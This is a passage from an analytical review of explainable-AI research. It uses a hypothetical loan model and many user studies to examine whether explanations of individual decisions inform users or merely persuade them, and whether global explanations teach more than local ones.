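For each patient, the paper's method finds a set of features that, if held fixed, guarantees the prediction. On average, this set contained 29% of the features when the guarantee had to hold only for small changes in the other features, and 61% when it had to hold across the whole range of the data. The broader guarantee is more useful, but a doctor has to read about twice as many features.

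More generally, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that many common explanations of single decisions are uninformative if there is no limit on how complex the model might be. They consider all the models that could be making the decisions, as far as the user knows. Learning the output for one applicant rules out some of these models. An explanation of that output counts as informative if it also rules out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of other cases. This requirement is easy to meet, since narrowing down the outputs for a few almost identical applicants would be enough. Yet without a limit on model complexity, gradients (the rate at which the output changes with each feature), Shapley values and most anchors and counterfactuals don't meet it. Giving the user more explanations doesn't help, as long as the number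 is finite.

The proof is easiest to follow for gradients. Any model that gives the right output for this applicant can be changed in a tiny region around her so that its gradient matches the explanation, while its outputs for everyone else in the sample stay the same. The explanation is therefore compatible with any behaviour elsewhere. Only explanations that contain a guarantee limit what the model can do for other people. An anchor that holds without exception fixes the decision for everyone it covers. A counterfactual that is certain to be the nearest one shows that everyone closer to the applicant gets the same decision as she does, but common search methods don't guarantee that they find the nearest one.

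It is hard to know how much this matters for a real bank. Somebody who allows for any model has to allow for ones that do something bizarre between any two applicants, and banks mostly don't use those. Günther and colleagues also prove that the same explanations become informative when the user knows the model is simple, such as a decision tree of limited depth. But the standard for "informative" is so low that the user may still not learn very much.

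A user seems to need some knowledge of the whole model before she can generalise from one explanation. If each feature in the loan model contributed separately to the score, an income of 80 would get the same Shapley value for every applicant, and what the officer learned from the salaried cases would also apply to the self-employed. She mistakenly assumes that the model works this way, and she could not have discovered the mistake from any single Shapley value.

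In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for SHAP and related methods. For fairly flexible models, including neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. They suggest that someone with a definite question may do better to run the model repeatedly and look at the outputs. The loan officer could resubmit a salaried applicant's file with the job type changed and see the score drop from 0.8 to 0.2.

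According to *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024), a typical local explanation covers only a very small region of possible inputs when a model uses many features. As a result, an auditor who sees only the model's decisions and their explanations often can't verify the explanations.

### Different answers for the same case

Attribution methods also give different results from one another, and the loan model shows how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. An income of 80 contributes 0 to the salaried applicant's 0.8 if you consider her income before you know her job, and 0.3 if you already know her job. SHAP assigns it 0.15. Herbinger and colleagues show that existing methods differ in the same way, with some assigning a feature none of the credit for its interactions with other features, some all of it, and some a share. Methods also differ in how they treat correlated features.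 These differences would disappear if there were no interactions or correlations.

Explanation methods often disagree in practice. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues in which LIME, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP frequently contradicted one another on four real datasets. Even a single method can give different answers. Many methods replace part of the input with something neutral, and somebody has to decide what counts as neutral. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a paper on flood detection in satellite radar images, describes how such choices can change the attributions for the same prediction.

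The explanation of a decision also depends on the type of model used. Thackshanaramana (2026) compared models across 24 datasets in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* and found that models with identical predictions could receive substantially different attributions. Attributions were mostly similar for models of the same type, but often differed between a tree-based model and a linear one. If two banks made the same decisions with different types of model, they might give the same applicant different reasons. It would then be unsafe for her to assume that the reasons describe how each bank treats applicants like her.

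This somewhat strengthens the premise. To generalise from an attribution, a user needs to know which other cases it applies to and which question it answers, but a bar chart of feature weights usually shows neither.

### The objection that local and global blur

The main objection is that the premise depends on a distinction between decision-level and model-level explanations, which Hoffman and colleagues found that people often blur when they explain things to each other. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) go further in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*. They argue that people seek explanations in order to generalise and predict, so explaining a decision is already an attempt to communicate a general rule. They consider the label "decision-level" misleading because the listener will apply the explanation to other decisions. They also find "model-level"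 ambiguous, since it can mean either an account of how the model came to be as it is or a summary of its behaviour over many cases.

This seems right as a description of listeners. The loan officer does take a general rule from the salaried cases, but it is the wrong one, and Jacovi and colleagues warn about this kind of mistake. In one of their examples, a model rates the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and the explanation highlights "Mexican". That highlight is compatible with two different rules. A reader might think that the model responds to the names of countries, in which case "Indian" should have a similar effect, or that it responds to types of food, in which case "fish" should.

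If people always generalise from the reasons given for a single decision, it is more important to tell them where those reasons stop applying. The objection that people generalise this way is therefore a reason not to call the explanations "local", but it does little to defend them.

Jacovi and colleagues' remedy is to let users test their rules on further cases and revise them when they fail. They count an explanation as successful if the user reaches a mental model that further observations don't contradict, however many rounds of testing that takes. In the loan model one round might be enough, because a self-employed applicant who earns 80 and scores 0.2 contradicts the officer's rule. But the officer has to come across such an applicant or think of trying one, and she is least likely to do so where the bank has few customers.

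The premise holds in a narrower form. A reason for one output shows how the system treats other cases only if it indicates which cases it covers, or if the user already knows enough about the model to work that out. An anchor is local but includes the conditions under which it applies, while the average size of the Shapley values is global but doesn't show the one thing the officer needs to know, so being local is not quite the problem. The bank could give a salaried applicant a good local reason by telling her that, for salaried people, every extra thousand in income adds 0.01 to the score. An officer who overheard this would know half of the model and would know to ask about the self-employed.

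## Explanations that persuade without informing

The loan officer who saw only salaried applicants wrongly concluded that a higher income always raises the score. She may still feel that she understands the model and accept its scores more readily than before. The critics' second premise is that any justification can make people more willing to accept a system without improving their understanding of it.

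Persuasion here means a change in people's acceptance of one output or the whole system. People understand a system better when they can predict more of its outputs on new cases, diagnose more of its errors, or correct more of them.

### Ratings and tests

Researchers can evaluate an explanation by asking people how they feel about it or by testing them. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 experiments and found both approaches. Researchers measure trust and the quality of explanations with ratings. Some also use ratings to measure how well people understand the AI, while others set knowledge tests or ask participants to predict the model's behaviour. Researchers mostly measure acceptance by counting how often people follow the AI's advice.

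| Measure | What the participant does | What can raise the score without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction or trust scale | Rates the explanation or the system | Clear wording or a professional look |
| Prediction test | Predicts the system's outputs for new cases | Guessing, if most outputs are alike |
| Elicited mental model | Describes how the system works, or why it might fail | Repeating phrases from the explanation |
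| Acceptance of advice | Follows or overrides the system | A habit of agreeing, unless researchers count right and wrong advice separately |

A satisfaction score cannot separate persuasion from understanding because either one can raise it. Suppose two loan officers rate the bank's explanations 6 out of 7. One can now predict how the model will score self-employed applicants, and the other just likes the chart. An officer's rating may even fall as her understanding grows, if she discovers that the model is more complicated than she had assumed.

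Mueller and colleagues measure satisfaction, mental models and performance separately. To measure mental models, they have asked participants why an AI system might fail, which is hard to answer well from a good impression alone. They also cite an experiment with a simulated diagnosis system in which explanations affected trust and satisfaction only when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis, so even ratings depend on when researchers ask for them.

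Some recent work still relies on user ratings. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) adds generated text to SHAP's charts, and in a survey of perceived understandability, users strongly preferred the text and charts together. The paper notes that there is no standard measure of how well end users understand explanations, and treats understanding as "inherently subjective". The preference is useful to designers, but participants could have had the same preference if the text had described the model wrongly. Only a test of how well they could predict the model's behavior would have shown the difference.

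### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overestimate their understanding of quite ordinary objects. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
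2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items.
4. They answered a question about each mechanism and read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Across several versions of this procedure, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

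One suggested cause is that people who can name the parts of a thing assume they know how the parts work together. A chart of Shapley values could easily encourage this mistake, because it shows the loan officer a list of named parts (income, job type) but not how they interact.

Psychologists disagree about what the drop in ratings shows. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions rather than an explanation of radio waves, and she may rate her understanding of how to use the device, too. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, similarly suggest that people judge different content before and after they explain. Meyers and colleagues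 (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. If so, trying to explain something may make people more modest in general without telling them much about the particular item.

In XAI, a drop in ratings is fairly weak evidence on its own. It shows that the first rating was unstable, but researchers need to compare that rating with what people can do to tell whether it was too high.

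### Shapley values on a lending site

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion among people without technical training who were using Shapley values. Participants played private lenders on a fictional crowd-lending site and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. The predictions came from a random forest, a model that combined the votes of 100 decision trees. Red shading marked facts that raised a borrower's predicted risk, and blue shading marked facts that lowered it. For one borrower, having three or more dependants took 7 percentage points off the average risk of 32%. Participants could also call up new sets of requests, or invent a borrower and see what the model predicted.

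Forty people took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online alone. At each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features and 7 meant they thought they knew how much each value counted and how the features might interact.

| Average self-rating | With a moderator | Online alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
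| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online group felt they understood more after seeing the explanations, and they stayed confident until they saw their results. Their final ratings of their own understanding were lower than those they gave before seeing any explanation. Of this group, 72% ended with a lower rating than they gave just after exploring the explanations, as did 63% of the moderated group.

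In six of the test's eight questions, participants placed a borrower's predicted risk in one of five bands. In the other two, they picked the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. Participants had learned something, but not much. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

The study seems to support the premise well, but it can't show whether the Shapley values improved anyone's ability to predict the model, because nobody took the test after seeing the predictions alone. The online group's extra confidence may also come partly from the additional time they spent with the table. The test was also hard relative to what people had said they knew. An average rating of 4.75 is only slightly above claiming to know the relative importance of the features, whereas most of the questions required estimating the risk to within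 a 20-point band. Part of the final drop could reflect surprise at how hard the questions were.

The participants who thought aloud showed more clearly what went wrong, and their mistakes were much the same as the loan officer's. One decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, and later found a borrower who broke the rule. Others remembered part of a pattern, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed the effect of another feature, such as gender. Some said they couldn't tell when to generalise from an unusual case.

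Writing down how the model worked significantly reduced confidence only in the moderated group, which had spent 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 3.8 minutes for the online group. In their 2019 review, Mueller and colleagues describe a related obstacle called "knowledge shields", which are arguments learners use to protect an oversimplified belief. Asking users to explain a system to themselves may therefore do little for those who are in a hurry or already have a theory they like.

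*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) compares people's sense of understanding with their test scores for several kinds of explanation. In its preliminary results, Shapley explanations improved understanding compared with no explanation, but people who received them overestimated how well they could generalise to other cases and wrongly thought they knew enough to change an outcome. Counterfactuals helped people change an outcome but made them significantly worse at generalising, perhaps because they drew attention to a few features that a person can alter. An explanation can evidently inform people about one thing and mislead them about another, which a single score for "understanding" may hide.

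### Acceptance without content

Some older experiments measured acceptance instead of confidence. *Explaining Recommendations* (2005), by Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney, tested whether explanations helped people judge recommended books or merely promoted the books. Participants rated a book after seeing only the explanation, then rated it again after reading about the book itself. An informative explanation should make the two ratings close, whereas a merely promotional one should inflate the first. A chart of similar readers' ratings led participants to overrate the book, while explanations based on the book's content or on the participant's own past ratings produced first ratings closer to the second.

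The design is neat because it measures promotion and information on the same scale, but it tests only what people learned about the book. A reader could judge the book accurately from a good list of keywords and still have no idea how the recommender would treat the next book.

A reason may persuade people even if it has no content. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had a stranger ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the stranger had five pages and gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When the stranger added "because I have to make copies", which told people nothing new, 93% agreed, almost as many as when the stranger gave the real reason of being in a rush (94%). When the stranger had twenty pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason.

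Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people, split into three groups, used a prototype that recommended food with real explanations, empty ones or none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones, but a study this small could easily have missed a moderate difference between them.

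In *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, Chromik (2021) takes seriously the possibility that explanations persuade without informing, because the company providing an explanation may have goals other than informing the user. He discusses empty explanations as a means of deception. Another is to give users a long notice in technical language so that they give up questioning the system. A company could do either and still claim to have explained its decisions.

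### Accepting right and wrong advice

The problem is most serious when an explanation makes people accept bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people advice on three sets of tasks from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The human-AI teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to this improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

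Bansal and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best team. A little arithmetic shows why such a benefit says so little about understanding. Suppose that the bank's model recommends approving or refusing each applicant and is right in a fraction *a* of cases. The officer follows a share *r* of its right recommendations and a share *w* of its wrong ones. Since there are only two options, she is correct whenever she follows right advice or overrides wrong advice, so her accuracy is

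a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Suppose a model gives a bank's loan officer the right recommendation for 80 out of 100 applicants, and she follows 70% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. She makes 66 correct decisions, 56 by following right recommendations and 10 by rejecting wrong ones. The bank then adds a persuasive chart that makes her 10 percentage points more likely to follow any recommendation, right or wrong. She now follows 80% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones, and makes 64 + 8 = 72 correct decisions.

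Her accuracy has gone up by six points, but she is no better at telling good advice from bad. She would be even more accurate, at 80%, if she accepted all of the model's advice. In general, if *r* and *w* both rise by *d*, accuracy rises by d × (2a − 1), which is positive for any model that is right more than half the time. The bank should look at the gap between *r* and *w* to find out whether the officer has learned anything from an explanation about when to rely on the model. In this example, the gap stays at 20 points.

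If accuracy stays flat while acceptance rises, as broadly happened in Bansal and colleagues' study, the gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations may even be shrinking. In the bank's case, the gap would shrink if the chart led the officer to accept two more right recommendations and two more wrong ones, because two is 2.5% of the 80 right recommendations but 10% of the 20 wrong ones.

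*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) reports a more direct test of whether explanations help people diagnose a system's limits. The system answered questions about pictures and gave reasons in ordinary language. The researchers sometimes gave it greyscale versions of the pictures, so it had no information about colour. The explanations did not help participants notice this limitation, and generally made them think the system was more competent than they would have thought without explanations.

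### Explanations that make checking cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They ran five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. Overreliance also depended on how difficult the explanation was and on the money offered for correct answers.

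This fits the photocopier experiment, where the empty reason had no effect when the favour was larger. It may also explain why the DARPA programme reported that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. People will often catch an error if the AI's reasons make it obvious.

However, a maze solution is unusually easy to check. Anyone can trace a suggested path with a finger and see whether it runs into a wall, without knowing anything about the AI. The explanation improves reliance by letting people check the answer, though they may understand the system no better afterward. A loan decision can't be checked this way. The officer can confirm that the applicant's income is 80, but whether the applicant will repay depends on the next few years, and a chart of feature weights doesn't make that any easier to find out.

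The research on mazes is good evidence against the claim that justifications always make people complacent, but weaker evidence against the premise itself, which is about understanding. It also suggests that designers could often prevent excessive reliance without teaching users how the system works, a possibility the critics tend to overlook.

Confidence scores are another example. If a model gives one recommendation a confidence of 55% and another 95%, an officer can check the first and accept the second, provided the scores are accurate. According to the experiments that Reinhard and colleagues review, such scores can help people match their trust to the system's reliability, but do not improve their understanding of the system, because the scores contain no information about its reasoning.

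The rest of that review reports mixed evidence. Explanations of why a system made a decision improved people's mental models in some experiments but had no significant effect in others. Counterfactuals reduced excessive reliance among both experts and laypeople in one study. In another, offering alternative answers made decisions worse when users were already very uncertain. Reinhard and colleagues analysed the experiments qualitatively, so they do not estimate how large or common these effects are.

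They also report that many researchers use mock-ups or have a person play the AI, to control how accurate the advice is. This makes sense in a study of acceptance, which needs a known number of wrong answers, but it is much less suitable for a study of understanding, because there may be no model behind the mock-up whose behaviour participants could learn to predict. The field may therefore have better evidence about when explanations persuade people than about when they inform them.

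### The case for persuasion

Liu, Su and Lease (2025) argue in *Rhetorical XAI* that designers should use persuasion rather than try to minimize it. They see every explanation as partly an argument, and think it should convey why an AI merits use as well as how it works, because users have other ways to solve their problem and must decide whether to adopt the AI. In their framework, which comes from product design and draws on Aristotle, an explanation can appeal to logic, to the credibility of the system and its developers, or to the user's emotions.

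They worry that, in practice, people may ignore a faithful explanation that doesn't address what matters to them. They cite a sales-prediction tool that was reportedly 90% accurate, but only 10% of sellers adopted it. Some less experienced sellers trusted it too much, and experienced ones disregarded it. A more accurate explanation of the algorithm would not obviously have helped with either problem.

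Liu and colleagues are right that designers cannot avoid persuasion. Someone has to choose the wording, the layout and which three of forty features to display, and each choice affects how convincing the explanation is. They are also right that refusing good advice is a mistake. If the experienced sellers would have made better decisions with the tool, persuading them to use it would have helped them.

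It also seems too strict to demand, as Mueller and colleagues once did, that people be persuaded only by understanding how an AI works. Most people take medicines whose workings they can't explain, and a good record in trials is an excellent reason to do so. A bank that tells its officers how often the model's past predictions were right gives them grounds to accept the model's scores, even if they learn nothing about how it works.

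Persuasion is a problem when it would work equally well for a bad system. An honest track record can't easily make people trust a bad system, because the record would be bad too. A professional layout can, and so can a fluent paragraph of reasons, which language models now write easily. An appeal to credibility, such as "The country's best hospitals tested this", is useful evidence if the tests were good, but otherwise it is only advertising.

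Liu and colleagues want explanations to help users calibrate their trust, so they would presumably accept this distinction. But if a designer makes an AI look more credible, users will accept more of its outputs, and the designer needs to know whether they are doing so for the right reasons. The simplest test is to mix wrong outputs in with right ones and see whether acceptance rises for both.

### Whether global explanations persuade too

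The critics direct this premise at justifications, but little in the evidence ties the problem to explanations of single decisions. Rozenblit and Keil asked people how a zipper works, so the classic illusion concerns the kind of general understanding that a global explanation is meant to supply. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* makes a similar point about teaching. People who watch a video on a natural phenomenon tend to assume that if they understand what they can observe, they also understand the underlying mechanism. A bank's short video about its scoring model could have the same effect on loan officers.

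Microsoft's *Make clear why the system did what it did*, a guideline for designers, warns that the mere presence of an explanation, whether global or local, can raise trust and lead to excessive reliance. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people trusted a decision aid more after learning why it might err, which is a further reason to apply the warning to both kinds of explanation.

A global explanation may in one respect be more persuasive than an explanation of a single decision. An officer who is given one reason for one refusal can easily tell that there is more to know. With a one-page guide called "How our model works", she loses that cue, and if the guide leaves out the reversal for the self-employed, she has no particular reason to look for it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) warns that people who believe in an authority can mistake a shallow explanation for a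 deep one, and predicts that such illusions will grow as AI makes answers easier to get.

There is some evidence that explanations do not always persuade without informing. In the experiments that Reinhard and colleagues review, explanations of a model's overall reasoning demanded the most mental effort, and some explanations made users doubt that the AI was consistent. Explanations that take effort to understand or expose awkward facts are less likely to give people a false sense of ease. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, people who received a transparent account of the whole algorithm felt better able to generalise to new cases than people who received Shapley values or counterfactuals, and they also did so better when tested.

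## Experiments comparing local and global explanations

The critics' third premise is that global explanations improve understanding more than local ones do. A direct test with the loan model would have one group of officers read the reasons for eight applicants' scores while another group spent the same time on the two rules for salaried and self-employed people. Both groups would then predict the scores of new applicants. Few experiments come close to this. Several test only one kind of explanation, or ask people how well they understand without testing them, and one uses an explanation that is probably not global, although it is described that way.

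### Ratings of a chatbot that got it wrong

Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust in AI diagnostic systems*, had 80 undergraduates play patients with stomach trouble. The students consulted MediBot, a simulated chatbot, over six simulated weeks, which took about 20 minutes. MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause of the symptoms, and prescribed a diet. The patients felt better for a week and then got worse. MediBot eventually dropped its diagnosis and ordered tests, which showed coeliac disease.

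Every week, one group received a local explanation, which was a bar chart of how likely each disease was and a short text on why MediBot had made its decision. A second group received a global explanation before the first consultation. It was a tutorial explaining that MediBot picks the most likely disease and will therefore sometimes be wrong, with one example of a correct first diagnosis and one in which only the second diagnosis was correct. The control group received neither explanation. The tutorial is close to what the critics ask for, because it warned students about the failure they were going to see.

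Each week the students rated MediBot's explanations on six scales, including satisfaction and trust, and the tutorial group's ratings were no better than the control group's. *Investigating the Impact of Explanation on Repairing Trust in AI Diagnostic Systems* (Alam, 2020), the thesis that first reported the experiment, gives the results for week 3, when the patients were getting worse but MediBot had not changed its diagnosis. The students given local reasons were significantly more satisfied that week than either other group, and found the explanations more useful and complete, but their trust was not significantly higher.

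These effects were small. Week-to-week changes in the benefit of explanations accounted for about 2% of the variation in satisfaction, and the groups' satisfaction did not differ significantly over the whole six weeks. With six scales, six weeks and three pairs of groups, there are also 108 possible comparisons, and about five would be significant by chance if explanations had no effect. The students were also rating "the explanations received from MediBot", though the tutorial group hadn't received any since before week 1.

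At the end, the students rated their agreement with four statements about MediBot on a five-point scale. The table shows how much each kind of explanation improved the answers compared with no explanation. The last column gives the p-value for the difference between the two kinds, which would have to be below 0.05 to count as significant.

| Statement | Gain from local reasons | Gain from global tutorial | Local against global |
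|---|---|---|---|
| I don't understand what MediBot is doing (less agreement is better) | 0.61 | 0.22 | p = 0.45 |
| MediBot is eliminating diseases systematically | 0.49 | 0.60 | p = 0.83 |
| MediBot is behaving erratically (less agreement is better) | 0.45 | 0.18 | p = 0.55 |
| I understand why MediBot changed its diagnosis | 0.73 | 0.63 | p = 0.90 |

Alam and Mueller's figures, given above, show no significant difference between the local and global explanations on any of the four statements, and the local group's ratings were slightly better on three. The figures do show that either kind of explanation produced better ratings than none on the second and fourth statements. Yet Alam and Mueller write that the global explanation produced significantly better ratings than the local one on the first two. The table in Alam's thesis does mark the differences between local and global on those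 two statements as significant, without giving their size, but Alam concludes there only that the tutorial may help patients understand the general method "as much as local justifications". Alam also describes the tutorial group as a small sample run after the other two, so participants may not have been randomly assigned to it.

The thesis therefore gives the third premise less support than Mueller and colleagues suggested when they cited it in 2021.

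Nobody tested whether the students understood MediBot. The question they answered each week was about the medical advice they had just read, and was meant to check that they were paying attention. The statement about systematic elimination describes how MediBot works, so a student could agree with it without having noticed this beforehand. A proper test might have been to ask students what MediBot would do if the coeliac test came back negative.

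Local reasons did as well as the tutorial, which isn't very surprising. Over six weeks, the bars for irritable bowel syndrome shrank and the bar for coeliac disease grew, so a student who looked at the charts in order could see the general method being applied. Mueller and colleagues had said in their 2019 review that something like this could happen.

The format of the explanations seems to have mattered too. In a second experiment with 113 other students, Alam and Mueller compared only local explanations. Written reasons alone did no better than no explanation while the diagnosis was going wrong, but written reasons with charts or examples of past patients kept satisfaction up.

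The more recent *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested whether AI-written text made seven types of XAI chart easier to understand. The text raised perceived understanding by almost the same amount for charts of single decisions (an estimated 0.36) and charts of whole models (0.32), and it raised trust about equally for both. Each scenario used a different type of chart, so the study can't separate the effect of the chart from the effect of the scenario.

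### All the rules or just one

In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate explanations and to say what they had learned from them. Their model was a decision tree that used the answers to a series of questions to predict whether a patient's risk of heart disease was high or low. The local explanation described the patient's path through the tree. The global explanation listed every path that led to high risk and showed which one the patient had followed, so it included the local explanation.

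In one example, the local explanation is that Mr Bender is at high risk because his weight is unhealthy and he drinks a lot, even if he isn't a heavy smoker and his cholesterol isn't high. The global explanation has four rules, including that all heavy smokers are at high risk and that everyone with high cholesterol is too.

Fifty people took part online, and the researchers analysed the answers of 49, most of them under 30. Each participant saw five patients, with a list of SHAP features for one, local explanations for two and global explanations for two. They ticked the features they thought the model used, before and after reading the explanation, and rated how well they understood what the model would do with another patient.

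| | Local, small tree | Local, larger tree | Global, small tree | Global, larger tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding (0 to 1) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Features wrongly ticked or left out | 7% | 13% | 19% | 30% |

People rated their understanding almost the same after local and global explanations, but they made significantly more errors after global ones. They also gave their highest ratings to the explanation that led to the most errors. So people's sense that they can predict the next patient is as unreliable after a global explanation as Chromik and colleagues found it to be after Shapley values.

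The two groups of answers had different answer keys, so the errors may not be evidence against the third premise. After a local explanation, the correct features were those on the patient's own path, while after a global one they were all the features in the tree. Someone who ticks smoking, total cholesterol, weight and alcohol for Mr Bender would get a perfect score after the local explanation. The same answer would count as an error after the global explanation, because one of the other rules includes a second type of cholesterol. Yet the person given the global explanation has read all four rules and may well know more about the model.

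Much of the confusion came from wording. People mixed up the various measures of cholesterol, and when a feature came after "even if", about half or more left it out. They did so understandably, since anyone who hears that Mr Bender is at risk even if he isn't a heavy smoker could easily decide that smoking is irrelevant. The four explanations also came from four different trees, fitted to patients of different ages and sexes, so the trees may account for some of the difference.

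Sivaprasad and colleagues sorted participants into groups with similar answers and concluded that most prefer global explanations. Eleven people favoured local explanations, 16 strongly favoured global ones, and the other 22 leaned only slightly towards global ones. But sorting people by their ratings tends to produce groups whose ratings differ, and the overall averages show no significant preference. Still, the split suggests that a single explanation may not suit every patient.

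### What a music tutorial taught

A much older experiment gives better evidence that a global explanation can teach people something. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) studied 62 people who used an internet radio called AuPair for five days. Only one of them had any background in computer science. AuPair chose songs for them, and they could correct its choices by rating a song, saying it was too mellow, or telling the station to prefer or avoid music matching a description such as "garage rock".

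Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. Thirty of them also spent 15 minutes learning how AuPair determined that two artists were similar, where it got the words that describe them, and what it could detect in an audio file. They then answered six multiple-choice questions. Each gave a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and four actions that might achieve it. A correct answer earned 1 to 4 points, depending on how many options the person had felt able to rule out, and a wrong answer lost points on the same scale.

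People who had learned how AuPair worked scored significantly higher, both right after the tutorial and five days later. The other group's average score didn't improve significantly over the five days, so just using the radio taught them little about it. Their confidence still rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, nearly the same as the first group's 5.3.

The results for correcting the station are much less clear. Neither the tutorial nor a high score on the test significantly affected how satisfied people were with their playlists. Kulesza and colleagues did find that people whose scores improved more between the first day and the fifth were more likely to think that correcting AuPair was worth the effort, but improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers. The link between improvement and satisfaction just missed significance (p = 0.053), so they slightly overstate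 the result when they write in the abstract that those who improved most were significantly more likely to get the radio working to their satisfaction.

It is also unclear whether learning led people to make more corrections or the reverse. Among people who had the longer tutorial, those whose understanding improved more also made more corrections, but they might have improved because they experimented more. Kulesza and colleagues reply that experimenting can't be the whole explanation, since people without the tutorial who made many corrections didn't improve. That is a fair point, but the researchers randomly assigned only the tutorial, not improvement, so the evidence that the tutorial taught people is much stronger than the evidence that learning helped them fix the radio. People may also have been unhappy for other reasons, such as AuPair's rather small library of about 5,300 artists.

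The 30 people who had the tutorial did not find AuPair more demanding to use than the 32 who did not have it. Of those who had the tutorial, 22 became more confident in their general ability with computers, compared with 16 of those who did not.

These results don't show that global explanations are better than local ones, because nobody received local ones. The control group got no explanation of AuPair's reasoning. A local explanation might have told listeners that AuPair picked a song because they had asked for "Merseybeat", and they could have learned a lot from a few days of such explanations. The researchers had also planned the tutorial by going through everything a user could do and describing how AuPair would respond, and the test covered similar material.

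### Explaining how an agent plays

Game-playing programs allow a more even comparison because researchers can train several that play differently and ask people to tell them apart. These programs, usually called agents, learn by trying moves and collecting rewards. One kind of global explanation for an agent is a strategy summary, which shows a few short clips from moments when the choice of move mattered most.

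Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, combined the two kinds of explanation for agents that play Pacman, a game in which the player eats pills in a maze while ghosts chase them. In two earlier experiments, with 40 and 48 people, participants picked the better of two agents more often after watching clips of important moments than after watching clips of typical play. The 2021 study added a saliency map of the screen for each move to such clips.

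The maps added little. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants found them hard to interpret correctly, perhaps partly because the maps kept changing as the clips played. The maps may also have been incomplete. Huber and colleagues scrambled the agent's neural network one layer at a time to see whether the maps changed, and found that they did not reflect the last layers well enough. Those layers turn what is on the screen into a choice of move, so a map could show that the agent was responding to a nearby ghost without showing why it went left.

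So the local explanation that did badly was a weak one, and Septon and colleagues tried a better one. They built agents that estimate the future reward from each possible move separately for each kind of reward, and then choose the move with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is a possible move, and Q_c(s, a) is the reward of kind c that the agent expects to collect if it makes that move. The sum runs over all the kinds of reward. The explanation of a move is a bar chart of these separate amounts. In Pacman, one bar might stand for eating ordinary pills and another for eating ghosts. The chart is faithful because the agent adds up the same numbers to choose its move.

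The researchers ran one experiment with 159 people and Pacman agents, and another with 127 people and agents that drive on a motorway. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. Participants saw five or eight moments from each agent's behaviour. An algorithm chose important moments for half of the groups and random moments for the others. Some groups watched clips, while others saw still pictures with reward charts. Participants then judged which of two rewards the agent favoured, or whether it was indifferent.

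Reward charts did better than strategy summaries. In both games, people who saw charts for random moments gave significantly more correct answers than people who watched clips of important moments. The choice of important moments helped by itself only in Pacman. Combining it with the charts made no significant difference overall, but may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. For the driver that slightly preferred speed to lane changes, the average success rates were:

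| What people saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| Important moments with reward charts | 55% |
| Random moments with reward charts | 44% |
| Clips of important moments | 26% |
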